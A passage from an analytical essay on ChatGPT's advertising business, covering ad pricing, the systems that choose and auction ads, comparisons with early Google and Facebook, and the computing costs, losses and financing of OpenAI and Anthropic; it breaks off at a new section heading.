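On May 5, 2026, OpenAI opened a self-service system called Ads Manager and let advertisers bid for clicks (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Google took 16 months after launching AdWords to start selling clicks. OpenAI, which could copy the system Google and Overture had developed, made the same change in three months.

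By late June, the price of showing an ad a thousand times in ChatGPT had fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). The $60 may have been partly a guess, like HotWired's $30,000 for a banner, since nobody had sold this kind of advertising on such a scale before. OpenAI also had more ad space to sell by then. The marketing software company Evertune examined more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses and found ads below about 13% of them, with a share as low as 6.7% for questions about games (Robinson, 2026, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*).

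The business grew quickly despite the lower price. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced a run rate of $1 billion and said that most campaigns now paid by the click or aimed at an outcome, such as a purchase. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. At an industry event in early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualized run rate had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

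| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100m | over 600 | 1 |
| End of August | $1bn | about 20,000 | over 40 |
| October | no figure | over 100,000 | 89 |
| Before the holiday season | $2bn | no figure | no figure |
| After Cyber Monday (November 30) | $3bn | no figure | no figure |

The $3 billion probably overstates the normal level, because shops advertise heavily around Cyber Monday. The $2 billion is a better guide. Converted to a monthly figure, it equals about 5% of OpenAI's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

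Advertising revenue for 2026 will be much lower than any of the recent run rates. If sales grew steadily between the dates in the table, the total for the year would be between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion. Doolpa reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2026 was $1 billion, while John Battelle, the search historian quoted earlier on GoTo, writes that the company promised $2.5 billion in the first year (*Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026).

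OpenAI has also sought advertisers through other companies. In September it opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI then signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads on many websites, to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT (*OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). Advertisers set their budgets and bids in the partner's software, but OpenAI still decides where each ad appears (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, 2026).

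These deals suggest that OpenAI has had more conversations suitable for ads than bids from advertisers. MySpace solved the same problem by letting Google sell its search and text ads in return for a guaranteed sum. OpenAI has no such guarantee, but it keeps control of the ad auction and the data.

### About a dollar per user

An advertising run rate of $1 billion spread over a billion weekly users is about $1 per user per year. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts weekly users at 1.2 billion in October. With that many users, the run rate was about $1.67 per user before the holidays and $2.50 after Cyber Monday.

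Meta's apps earned $57.03 per daily user in 2025. Google's search engine earned more than $200 billion that year. Google does not publish how many people use it, but if it has four billion users, it earned more than $50 per user. The three companies count users differently, and ChatGPT's total includes subscribers who see no ads, but these differences are far too small to explain a gap of more than twentyfold in revenue per user.

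Facebook's early years are a closer match for ChatGPT. In 2011, when Facebook showed no ads on phones, it earned about $3.70 in advertising revenue per monthly user, counting users at the end of the year. ChatGPT's highest run rate for advertising revenue per user is about two thirds of that, before adjusting for inflation.

Most of the gap with Meta probably comes from the small number of ads. At $25 per thousand displays, each ad brings in 2.5 cents, so $1 per user means 40 ads a year, or less than one a week. At that price, Meta would have to show each daily user about six ads a day to earn $57. People who scroll through a feed for half an hour can easily see that many. Someone who asks ChatGPT two questions a day would see an ad about once every four days at June's ad load. Even an ad below every answer, about eight times that ad load, would raise December's $2.50 to less than $20, even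 if the price per ad did not fall.

ChatGPT's ads compare much better with early Google and Facebook ads on total revenue than on revenue per user. Battelle estimated in September that they would bring in half a billion dollars in their first full year. By his inflation-adjusted figures, that is about three times what Google made in its first year with AdWords ($169 million) and about six times what Facebook made in its first year with feed advertising ($80 million). His Google figure seems to include licensing revenue, since Google's advertising revenue in 2001 was only $66.9 million and prices have less than doubled since then. Comparing advertising alone would therefore favour OpenAI even more. But OpenAI started with an audience that Google and Facebook took years to build.

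Battelle also points out that less than 5% of corporate marketing budgets went to digital advertising in 2001, compared with more than 70% now. Google could grow by taking ad revenue from newspapers and television, but OpenAI has to take much of its ad revenue from Google, Meta and Amazon, which have more data about whether their ads work.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

When someone asks ChatGPT which boots to take for a week's walking in Scotland, a separate system, not the model that writes the answer, chooses the ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps.

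The system first turns the conversation into search queries, such as "waterproof walking boots", and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Two texts about similar things have similar numbers even if they share no words, so an ad for "all-weather hill footwear" can match a question about boots for Scotland. The system then uses an index to find ads whose numbers are close to the conversation's, without having to check every ad.

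A language model trained for the purpose also processes the conversation and selects candidate ads. It could detect, for example, that the user already owns boots and is asking about socks. The system then checks whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response from the user. Other filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, keep campaigns within their budgets and remove duplicates.

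An auction, rather than the language model, sets the placement and price of ads in ChatGPT. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, similar to Google's. The page gives no formula for relevance. As with Google's quality scores, a change in how OpenAI calculates relevance could raise an advertiser's price even if no one changes a bid.

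A last check can remove an ad that is unsuitable or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The advertising system runs separately from the one that writes the answer, so a fault in it does not delay the answer. But choosing an ad now partly relies on language models, so it takes more computing than picking a banner did.

Advertisers in ChatGPT write a "context hint" instead of bidding on keywords. The hint describes, in up to 280 characters, the conversations where their product might be relevant, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). It guides the matching but does not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. Hints suit long conversations, which rarely contain one phrase that an advertiser could have predicted. They also give advertisers less control than keywords do, although some advertisers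 can exclude particular phrases. The court in the Google case objected that advertisers could no longer opt out of keyword matching, and ChatGPT has never offered them exact keywords.

OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. An advertiser who paid the full bid would spend as much as one who paid $25 per thousand displays if about 0.8% of displays led to a click at $3, or 0.5% at $5. At lower click rates, paying by the click is cheaper.

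### What advertisers cannot see

OpenAI does not share users' chats, chat histories or personal details with advertisers. It gives them totals, such as the number of displays, clicks and purchases. This protects users, but it makes it hard for advertisers to find out which conversations lead to sales.

In an invented example, a boot shop pays $4 per click and gets 100 clicks. Half come from people choosing new boots, and four of them buy a pair. The other half come from people asking how to waterproof boots they already own, and none of them buy. The shop sees only that it spent $400 on four sales, or $100 each. If it could tell the two kinds of conversation apart, it could stop paying for the second and get its sales for $50 each. Search advertisers could traditionally do this by checking search terms. On ChatGPT the shop can instead rewrite its hint and see whether the average improves.

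OpenAI can help a shop find likely buyers. The shop can report purchases to OpenAI through a pixel, a piece of code on its website, or directly from its own computers. OpenAI then knows what people were discussing and who bought something, so its system can favour conversations similar to those that led to sales. But the shop has to trust the company selling the ads to decide which ones are worth buying. If the shop chooses to pay by the click, it still pays for clicks that lead to no sale, even when OpenAI optimises for purchases.

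Advertisers also need to know whether customers would have bought without seeing the ads. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with measurement companies on experiments that compare regions. If a shop advertises in some regions and not in similar ones, the difference in sales gives an estimate of the ads' effect without anyone having to read a conversation.

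The early results favour OpenAI, but OpenAI and its partners chose which ones to publish. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer it attributed to ChatGPT's ads than its average for paid search, though some of those customers might have signed up without the ads. The wellness brand Dose has better evidence, because its measurement company found a statistically significant increase in sales, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI also reports that an online shop's sales were three times its spending on ads over 28 days. The shop would have made money only if it kept more than a third of the sale price after paying for the goods.

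Several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate, some advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT's ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The number of advertisers has grown fivefold since then, but many of them may still be experimenting. Their spending after the holidays will be better evidence of whether the ads work.

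Advertisers also miss many of the people they might most want to reach, because users of Plus, Pro and the business plans see no ads. A company that sells accounting software, for example, can't advertise to someone using ChatGPT on an employer's plan. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Emma Lurie and colleagues ran an audit with 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that most ads were for consumer goods.

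### What other companies chose

Google put ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, before OpenAI put any in ChatGPT. It extended them to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The ads come from existing search campaigns, so Google did not have to find new advertisers. It also had little choice about advertising there, because a summary that answers the question can replace a page of results that would have earned money from clicks.

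Google was more cautious with the Gemini app. In January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, it said it had no current plans for ads there. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said of OpenAI's decision, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue." Google can use revenue from its search engine to keep its chatbot free of ads, and doing so puts pressure on a rival that has no search engine.

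Microsoft started earliest, putting ads in the chatbot of its search engine Bing in February 2023. According to Chris Ungureanu's website, Microsoft says that people click on ads in Copilot, the chatbot's successor, 73% more often than on ordinary search ads and are 16% more likely to buy. These rates could be high because Microsoft shows ads only in the most promising conversations. They also don't measure how much Copilot earns. Like Google, Microsoft can use campaigns that its search advertisers already run.

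Meta had not disclosed any paid placements in its chatbot by May 2026, according to a survey of official policies in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). It can earn money from chatbot conversations by using them to choose ads for its feeds. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that the money would help pay for its chips.

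Perplexity began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but later gave up advertising. Its executives said that ads could make users doubt the answers. Perplexity also had a much smaller audience than ChatGPT and no existing advertisers to draw on.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. The promise rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that the user has not asked for. Anthropic argued that an advertising business would give it a reason to steer conversations towards a sale. It also gives up less revenue by forgoing ads than OpenAI would, because most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses that pay by the token. The promise may also help it sell to those businesses.

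### When to show an ad

A company that does show ads must decide which answers to put them on. Luyang Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University model this choice in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026). For each question from a user who does not subscribe, the company can answer with an ad or without one. An ad brings in money now. An answer without one makes the user more likely to come back and eventually subscribe. The company should show an ad if

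*P* × *R* ≥ *β* × (*F* − *A*)

where *P* is the chance that the user reads an answer with an ad, *R* is what the ad earns if they do, and *F* and *A* are the user's expected future value after an answer without an ad and with one. The discount factor *β*, a number below one, makes future money count for less. The cost of computing the answer does not appear because it is the same either way.

Suppose an ad earns 2.5 cents and 80% of users read the answer, so *P* × *R* is two cents. A future subscriber is worth $100 in profit, and *β* is 0.95. For a casual user, leaving out the ad raises the chance of subscribing by one in 10,000, which is worth just under one cent, so the company should show the ad. For a regular user, it raises the chance by five in 10,000, worth almost five cents, and the company should leave the ad out. If the regular user asks about travel insurance and an advertiser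 offers 25 cents, the ad is worth showing after all. (These figures are invented and simplify the model.)

The table lists what moves the cutoff. The last three rows apply to users who are about to subscribe.

| If this rises | Ads become | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from an ad on this question | more worthwhile | the payoff now is larger |
| The user's dislike of ads | less worthwhile | the user is more likely to leave |
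| The benefit of an answer without an ad | less worthwhile | it moves the user closer to subscribing |
| The weight on future revenue | less worthwhile | keeping the user matters more |
| The quality of competing chatbots | less worthwhile | the user can leave more easily |
| Cost of serving a free user | less worthwhile | moving the user to a paid plan saves more |
| Cost of serving a subscriber | more worthwhile | each subscription earns less |
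| Subscription price | less worthwhile | each subscription earns more |

The more it costs to serve free users, the more valuable it is to get them to subscribe, because their future questions will also cost the company money as long as they stay on the free version. This may be surprising, since expensive answers seem like a reason to show more ads, but an ad doesn't reduce the cost of an answer the company has already decided to give.

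Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods. They compared it with always showing ads, never showing them, and a short-sighted policy that looked only one period ahead. Always showing ads brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscription growth. Never showing them kept the most users and won the most subscribers, but had the highest short-term cost. The short-sighted policy relied too much on immediate revenue, and switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for the users already lost. The researchers also varied four conditions, including competition and computing costs, and report that the advantage of adapting to each user persisted.

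The simulation uses no data on real chatbot users, and many of the results follow directly from its assumptions. In the model, only answers without ads help persuade someone to subscribe, so an excellent answer with a small ad below it contributes nothing. That seems too strict for ads like ChatGPT's. The model also treats subscriptions as permanent and free of ads, while Go subscribers can cancel and do see ads. The result about competition depends on assuming that leaving out ads has a greater long-term advantage when rivals are better. This is plausible, but the result adds little to the assumption.

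OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few users dismissed them. This is mildly encouraging for advertising, but six weeks is too short to tell whether the ads gradually lead people to use ChatGPT less or decide not to subscribe. An experiment that withheld ads from a random group of users for a year would measure *F* − *A* directly. OpenAI has enough users to run one, though it would have little reason to publish a bad result.

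### Auctions for places inside the text

OpenAI can use a fairly ordinary auction because its ads sit below the answer. Ads within the answer are harder to sell because generated text has no fixed slots for them and an ad can change the sentences around it. Researchers have designed auctions for these ads too.

MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed a way to auction ad placements in chatbot answers in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). Their method divides an answer into segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, and holds an auction for each one. An advertiser's chance of winning is proportional to its bid multiplied by its relevance. The language model then writes the segment, including the winning ad.

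In the earlier example, the bids multiplied by the expected click-through rates were $0.10 for advertiser A, $0.06 for B and $0.04 for C. Google would give A the top place every time. If the click-through rates measured relevance, the segment auction would give A each segment with a chance of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. To choose the winner, the auction adds random numbers to the advertisers' scores, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers. This pricing rule gives advertisers no reason to hide what a click is worth to them. Choosing at random gives up some immediate value in return for variety, so that a long answer doesn't mention the same boot shop in every paragraph.

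Paul Duetting and colleagues went further in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), with an auction for every token. Each advertiser has its own language model, which gives a probability for each possible next token. In one version, the auction averages these probabilities, weighted by the bids. Suppose an airline and a hotel are sharing an ad for Hawaii. The airline bids $2 and its model gives the word "flights" a probability of 60%, while the hotel bids $1 and its model gives the word 10%. The combined probability is

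(2 × 60% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 3 ≈ 43%

If the hotel raises its bid, the text gradually becomes more about the hotel, so neither company has to win the whole ad. The researchers show that prices similar to those in a second-price auction are possible if a higher bid always moves the text closer to what that advertiser wants.

The token auction would be expensive to run because every advertiser's model has to process every token, and the cost could easily use up the revenue from an ad worth 2.5 cents. The auction also doesn't settle what advertisers should pay for. A reader can learn about a hotel from a sentence and book it a week later without clicking on anything, and advertisers on ChatGPT already find it hard to measure what happens after a click.

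## The cost of serving users, and who pays until revenue covers it

An ad worth 2.5 cents can pay for an answer only if the answer costs less than that to compute. OpenAI's total revenue still falls far short of its costs, and investors and suppliers pay the difference. Google and Facebook also spent more than they earned at first, but for a much shorter time and by much smaller amounts.

### Capital before profit

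Google lost a total of $20.8 million in 1999 and 2000 and made a profit in 2001. By then it had raised about $36 million, most of it from two venture capital firms and Yahoo. Facebook needed more money. Venture capitalists invested about $40 million between 2004 and 2006, Microsoft paid $240 million for its shares in 2007, and the Russian investor Digital Sky Technologies put in $200 million in 2009, the first year Facebook's revenue covered its costs.

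Serving users soon took only a small part of Google's revenue. Its cost of revenue fell from 32% of net revenue in 2000 to 13% in 2003, based on figures in Google's 2004 filing, and research and development took another 9%. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, about 58% of its $13 billion in revenue. It spent another $19.2 billion on research and development, according to TechSpot.

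OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $38.5 billion, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its operating loss, which leaves out financial items, was $20.9 billion. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year, though in the summer it had expected to spend roughly $22 billion (Fortune, 2025). That forecast may have left out some costs, such as stock-based pay.

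OpenAI's losses have continued to grow, though more slowly than its revenue. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, while revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted loss excludes pay in shares, which was another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, JRJ reported. Including that pay, OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue that quarter.

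| Company | Losses | First covered its costs | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20.8m (1999 and 2000) | 2001 | about $36m |
| Facebook | $194m (2007 and 2008) | 2009 | over $480m |
| OpenAI | $38.5bn (2025) | not yet | $122bn in March 2026 alone |
| Anthropic | $0.7bn, operating (first half of 2026) | one quarter of 2026 | $141.1bn by June 2026 |

Raising money is different from using it up. Anthropic still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion at the end of June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so it had used up only about $9 billion. (Tully gives a lower figure for its cash, $122 billion, which would make the difference about $19 billion.)

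OpenAI is using up its money faster. In July it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would take in from 2026 to 2030, including investment in equipment, down from about $305 billion in its May forecast (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). At the current rate, the $122 billion could run out as early as 2028, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported. Later projections, which are unverified, put the cash outflow at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, and include plans to raise up to $20 billion more (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027*, 2026).

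### What an answer costs

The cost of a token depends on what a chip costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that time:

Cost per token = hourly cost of the chip ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)

Suppose a chip costs $3.60 an hour, including electricity, and writes 1,000 tokens a second at full load, or 3.6 million an hour. A million tokens then cost $1. If the company uses only half of the chip's capacity, they cost $2, and a 500-token answer costs a tenth of a cent. If the model also writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the answer costs four times as much. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of reading the question.)

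Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully. Electricity costs much less than people often assume. One of Nvidia's recent chips uses roughly 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 20 cents an hour. Renting the chip costs around $4 an hour. Both hourly figures are estimates. Even where electricity is inexpensive, a shortage of it can delay a data centre.

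The share of capacity in use has a large effect on the cost of each answer. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the parts of the model it needs from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculations. FutureSearch, a research company, describes memory speed as the main limit on running models. But the chip can fetch the model once and use it for many customers' answers at the same time, so a busy service pays less per answer than a quiet one with the same equipment. Demand varies over the day, and a company with enough chips for its busiest hour will have idle ones at night unless it can sell that time at a discount or use it for training.

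OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was about $11 per weekly user, assuming ChatGPT averaged 700 million weekly users. Subscribers and businesses use the models much more than free users do, so a free user must have cost less. But even at a quarter of the average, a free user would have cost $2.70 a year, more than the $1.67 per user that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in before the 2026 holidays.

### Why the total keeps rising

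The price of a given level of AI ability falls very fast. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, of a median 50-fold fall per year. It also cites Qwen 3.5-35B, a Chinese model with published weights, which matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and is priced at $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $3. These are prices rather than costs, and a model can match another on a benchmark without being as useful for real work.

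But customers have also been using far more tokens. If the cost per token falls by 80% and the number of tokens rises tenfold, the total cost doubles. OpenAI's cost of revenue nearly tripled in 2025, from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

A company can afford rising computing costs if its revenue rises faster. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its computing costs had quadrupled over the previous year, but its revenue had grown almost fifteenfold.

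### A margin on each answer, a loss on each model

Estimates of the gross margin on language models, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, vary widely. Epoch AI estimated a margin of about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's margin on Claude Opus 4.7 above 70%. OpenAI's reported cost of revenue implies a margin of about 42% for 2025, but *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives an adjusted figure of 33%, down from 40% the year before. Companies and analysts can differ on whether to include the cost of free users, which may explain part of the gap.

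The average margin can also hide lower margins on the newest models. FutureSearch had predicted that margins would stay above 50% through 2025, and they did on average, but not on the most advanced models. The average stayed above 50% because customers moved to cheaper, older models and because of deals with large companies.

Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing the model, so a company can have a positive margin and still lose money on the model. Suppose a company sells answers for 10 cents each and spends 6 cents per answer on inference. It keeps 4 cents, a margin of 40%. If the model cost $4 billion to develop, the company has to sell 100 billion answers to recover that. If a rival's better model takes its customers after 60 billion answers, the company has recovered only $2.4 billion and loses $1.6 billion. If it sells 150 billion answers before the model is replaced, it makes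 a profit of $2 billion.

OpenAI seems to have replaced GPT-5 before the model brought in enough money to cover research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference in the roughly four months when GPT-5 was its main model. At a 30% margin, that implies revenue of about $5.7 billion, with $1.7 billion left after inference. Staff and marketing took another $1.5 billion, which left at most $0.2 billion for research and development. OpenAI spent an average of $6.4 billion on it every four months that year.

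Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an AI company can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his simplified example, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the next one costs ten times as much. The last row extends the example to show what would happen if training costs stopped growing.

| Year | Earned by the existing model | Training the next one | Company's result |
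|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn |
| 2 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn |
| 3 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn |
| 4 | $20bn | $10bn | $10bn |

*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that this assumes customers will pay enough for each improvement, and that one disappointing model could leave the company with a huge investment it never recovers. Competing models with published weights also shorten the time in which a company can charge high prices for an expensive model.

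OpenAI's accounts do not fit the example well. The company spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024. In 2025 it had about $5.5 billion left after its cost of revenue, before paying for marketing. So it did not earn back its 2024 research spending the next year, let alone twice over. This is a crude test, because some of that research will pay off later or not at all. Anthropic did better in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue covered all its operating costs, including research, but it made an operating loss again the next quarter.

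### How to read Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, and positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3bn |
| Operating costs | −$17.0bn |
| Operating loss | −$0.7bn |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −$72.4bn |
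| Other items | −$7.7bn |
| Net loss | −$80.7bn |

(The amounts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 million, and the lender can take 1% of the company instead of repayment. If the company's value rises to $1 billion, that 1% is worth $10 million. The company now owes something worth $9 million more than it borrowed, and it records the difference as a loss. It pays no cash, but the existing shareholders will own a smaller part of a more valuable company. In the same way, Anthropic's reported loss grew as its value rose.

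Parekh says the "other items" include another $8.8 billion from similar accounting, partly offset by income. The charge for convertible notes also explains most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, as Nolan reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the notes had effectively already become shares, so this kind of loss should not continue.

Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million includes share-based pay and non-cash donations. Without them, it would have had an operating profit of $1.6 billion. The rest of its $3.9 billion in operating cash flow probably came from sources such as interest and differences in when customers and suppliers pay. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. That left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

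Cash flow for one half-year gives little idea of what Anthropic has agreed to pay later.

### Computing bought years ahead

Anthropic had commitments of roughly $800 billion when it filed for its share sale in October, and $895.4 billion in the November 2 version of the filing. Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure over about two decades, according to Rijo. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure by 2030. That is slightly more than the roughly $840 billion in revenue it expects from 2026 to 2030, and it doesn't include staff pay. Its forecast cash outflow is much smaller because partners are financing much of the construction, Stan says.

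AI companies sign such long contracts partly because computing rented at short notice costs more, as it did for Anthropic in the third quarter. But the contracts require them to pay even if customers do not come.

The total overstates how much Anthropic would have to pay in a bad year, because the company can cancel some contracts early. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to $45 billion. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so Anthropic could end the contract after paying about $3.75 billion. Tully found seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing, of which 70%, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled.

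If growth stopped, Anthropic's leases for Google's chips would be a heavy burden on their own. The five-year leases, which Anthropic arranged through the chip designer Broadcom, come to about $161 billion, or $32 billion a year. Its revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, and customers have committed to far less than that in future purchases.

If revenue fell short, Anthropic could use its cash, train fewer models or rent unused chips to others. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale in November added $81.3 billion. The total is about half of the $441 billion. Renting out chips would work if Anthropic alone were in trouble, but if demand for AI were weak everywhere, other companies would have spare chips too, and the rent would fall. Anthropic would then have to ask its suppliers for easier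 terms, and they might agree because they would lose more if it went bankrupt.

Before they were profitable, Google and Facebook never faced this risk on anything like the same scale. They could buy servers as users arrived, so if growth had stopped, they would have had some spare machines rather than years of payments.

### Money from suppliers

Many of the companies that sell computing to OpenAI and Anthropic also invest in them. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, according to *OpenAI, adding it up*. Anthropic's round in May included $15 billion from large cloud providers, $5 billion of it from Amazon, while the company was signing agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom (*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026)).

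Suppliers can also guarantee debt used to buy chips for an AI company. A separate company bought some of Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were worth less than the debt, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders.

Critics call this money circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and a $7 billion profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. It actually has $3 billion less in cash, plus shares in the AI company. The investment will have been excellent if those shares are one day worth $20 billion, but if they become worthless, the sales never reflected real demand. In the late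 1990s Lucent and Nortel lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment, and lost much of it when those customers failed.

The usual reply is that investing in a customer is fine as long as the customer has real customers of its own. Anthropic looks much better than OpenAI on that test. In the second quarter of 2026, its customers paid it $11.6 billion, about twice its computing costs of $5.6 billion. Most of the money it had raised was still in the bank, so that money could not have paid its suppliers. Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups spending investors' money, but large established companies buy from it too.

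OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's total revenue that year. Investors are still paying for much of its computing, since its revenue covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue is real and growing fast, so the money isn't purely circular. But Wallstreetcn points out that suppliers such as Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data centre business depend on OpenAI's contracts for much of their future revenue, so they would suffer if it could not raise more money.

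### Money from advertising

Google and Meta don't need outside investors to pay for their chatbots. Meta made an operating profit of $22.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from advertising. That was enough to cover OpenAI's adjusted third-quarter loss twice. Google also used its own profits to support YouTube, which it bought in 2006. Video was expensive to store and send, and analysts thought YouTube was still losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in 2009, but Google could cover the losses until YouTube's advertising revenue met its costs.

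Outsiders can't easily tell how much Google and Meta spend to keep their chatbots free or cheap, because neither company reports a separate profit or loss for its chatbot. Advertising profits also pay for some of the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, so people who click on search ads indirectly help finance one of Google's competitors.

### Paying for a place on the phone

A company whose revenue covers the cost of its answers may still have to pay to reach users. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, according to court documents from the antitrust case against Google. Apple receives a share of the revenue from Safari searches, 36% according to trial testimony, so Google pays more only when it earns more from those searches.

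A chatbot company has much less revenue per user to share. If Google's search engine earns $50 a year per user, 36% of that is $18. For ChatGPT, 36% of ad revenue per user after Cyber Monday is 90 cents.

Deals to distribute AI assistants have taken several forms. In January 2025, Google began paying Samsung a fixed monthly amount per device, plus a share of Gemini's advertising revenue, to install Gemini on its phones. When Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, neither company was reported to be paying the other. OpenAI gained access to Apple's users, and Apple could offer a chatbot without building one. In November 2025, Perplexity agreed to pay Snap $400 million in cash and shares to put its search engine into Snapchat, but three months later the companies still had not agreed on a wide release.

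In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would power a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year. In search, Google pays Apple because each user brings in advertising revenue, but with Siri the payment goes the other way because someone has to cover the cost of the answers.

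## What advertising did to search and social products, and whether assistants face the same pressure

In 1998, when Google was still a research project at Stanford University, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, already worried that funding search through advertising would distort the results. They added an appendix on the subject to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that described how Google worked. One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that took money from phone companies would find it hard to justify that result to its advertisers. They expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users, in ways that users would struggle to detect. They also pointed out that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people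 need to find what they want.

Two years later Google was selling advertisements. Unlike Open Text, it didn't sell places among the results, and in October 2000 it described its AdWords ads as "clearly separate from the search results" (quoted by a reader in *Our approach to advertising*, an online discussion of OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT). Keeping ads separate prevents the crudest kind of bias, but Google still earned more when people clicked on an ad instead of an ordinary result, so it had a reason to show more ads and make them harder to recognise.

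### Paid results that look like unpaid ones

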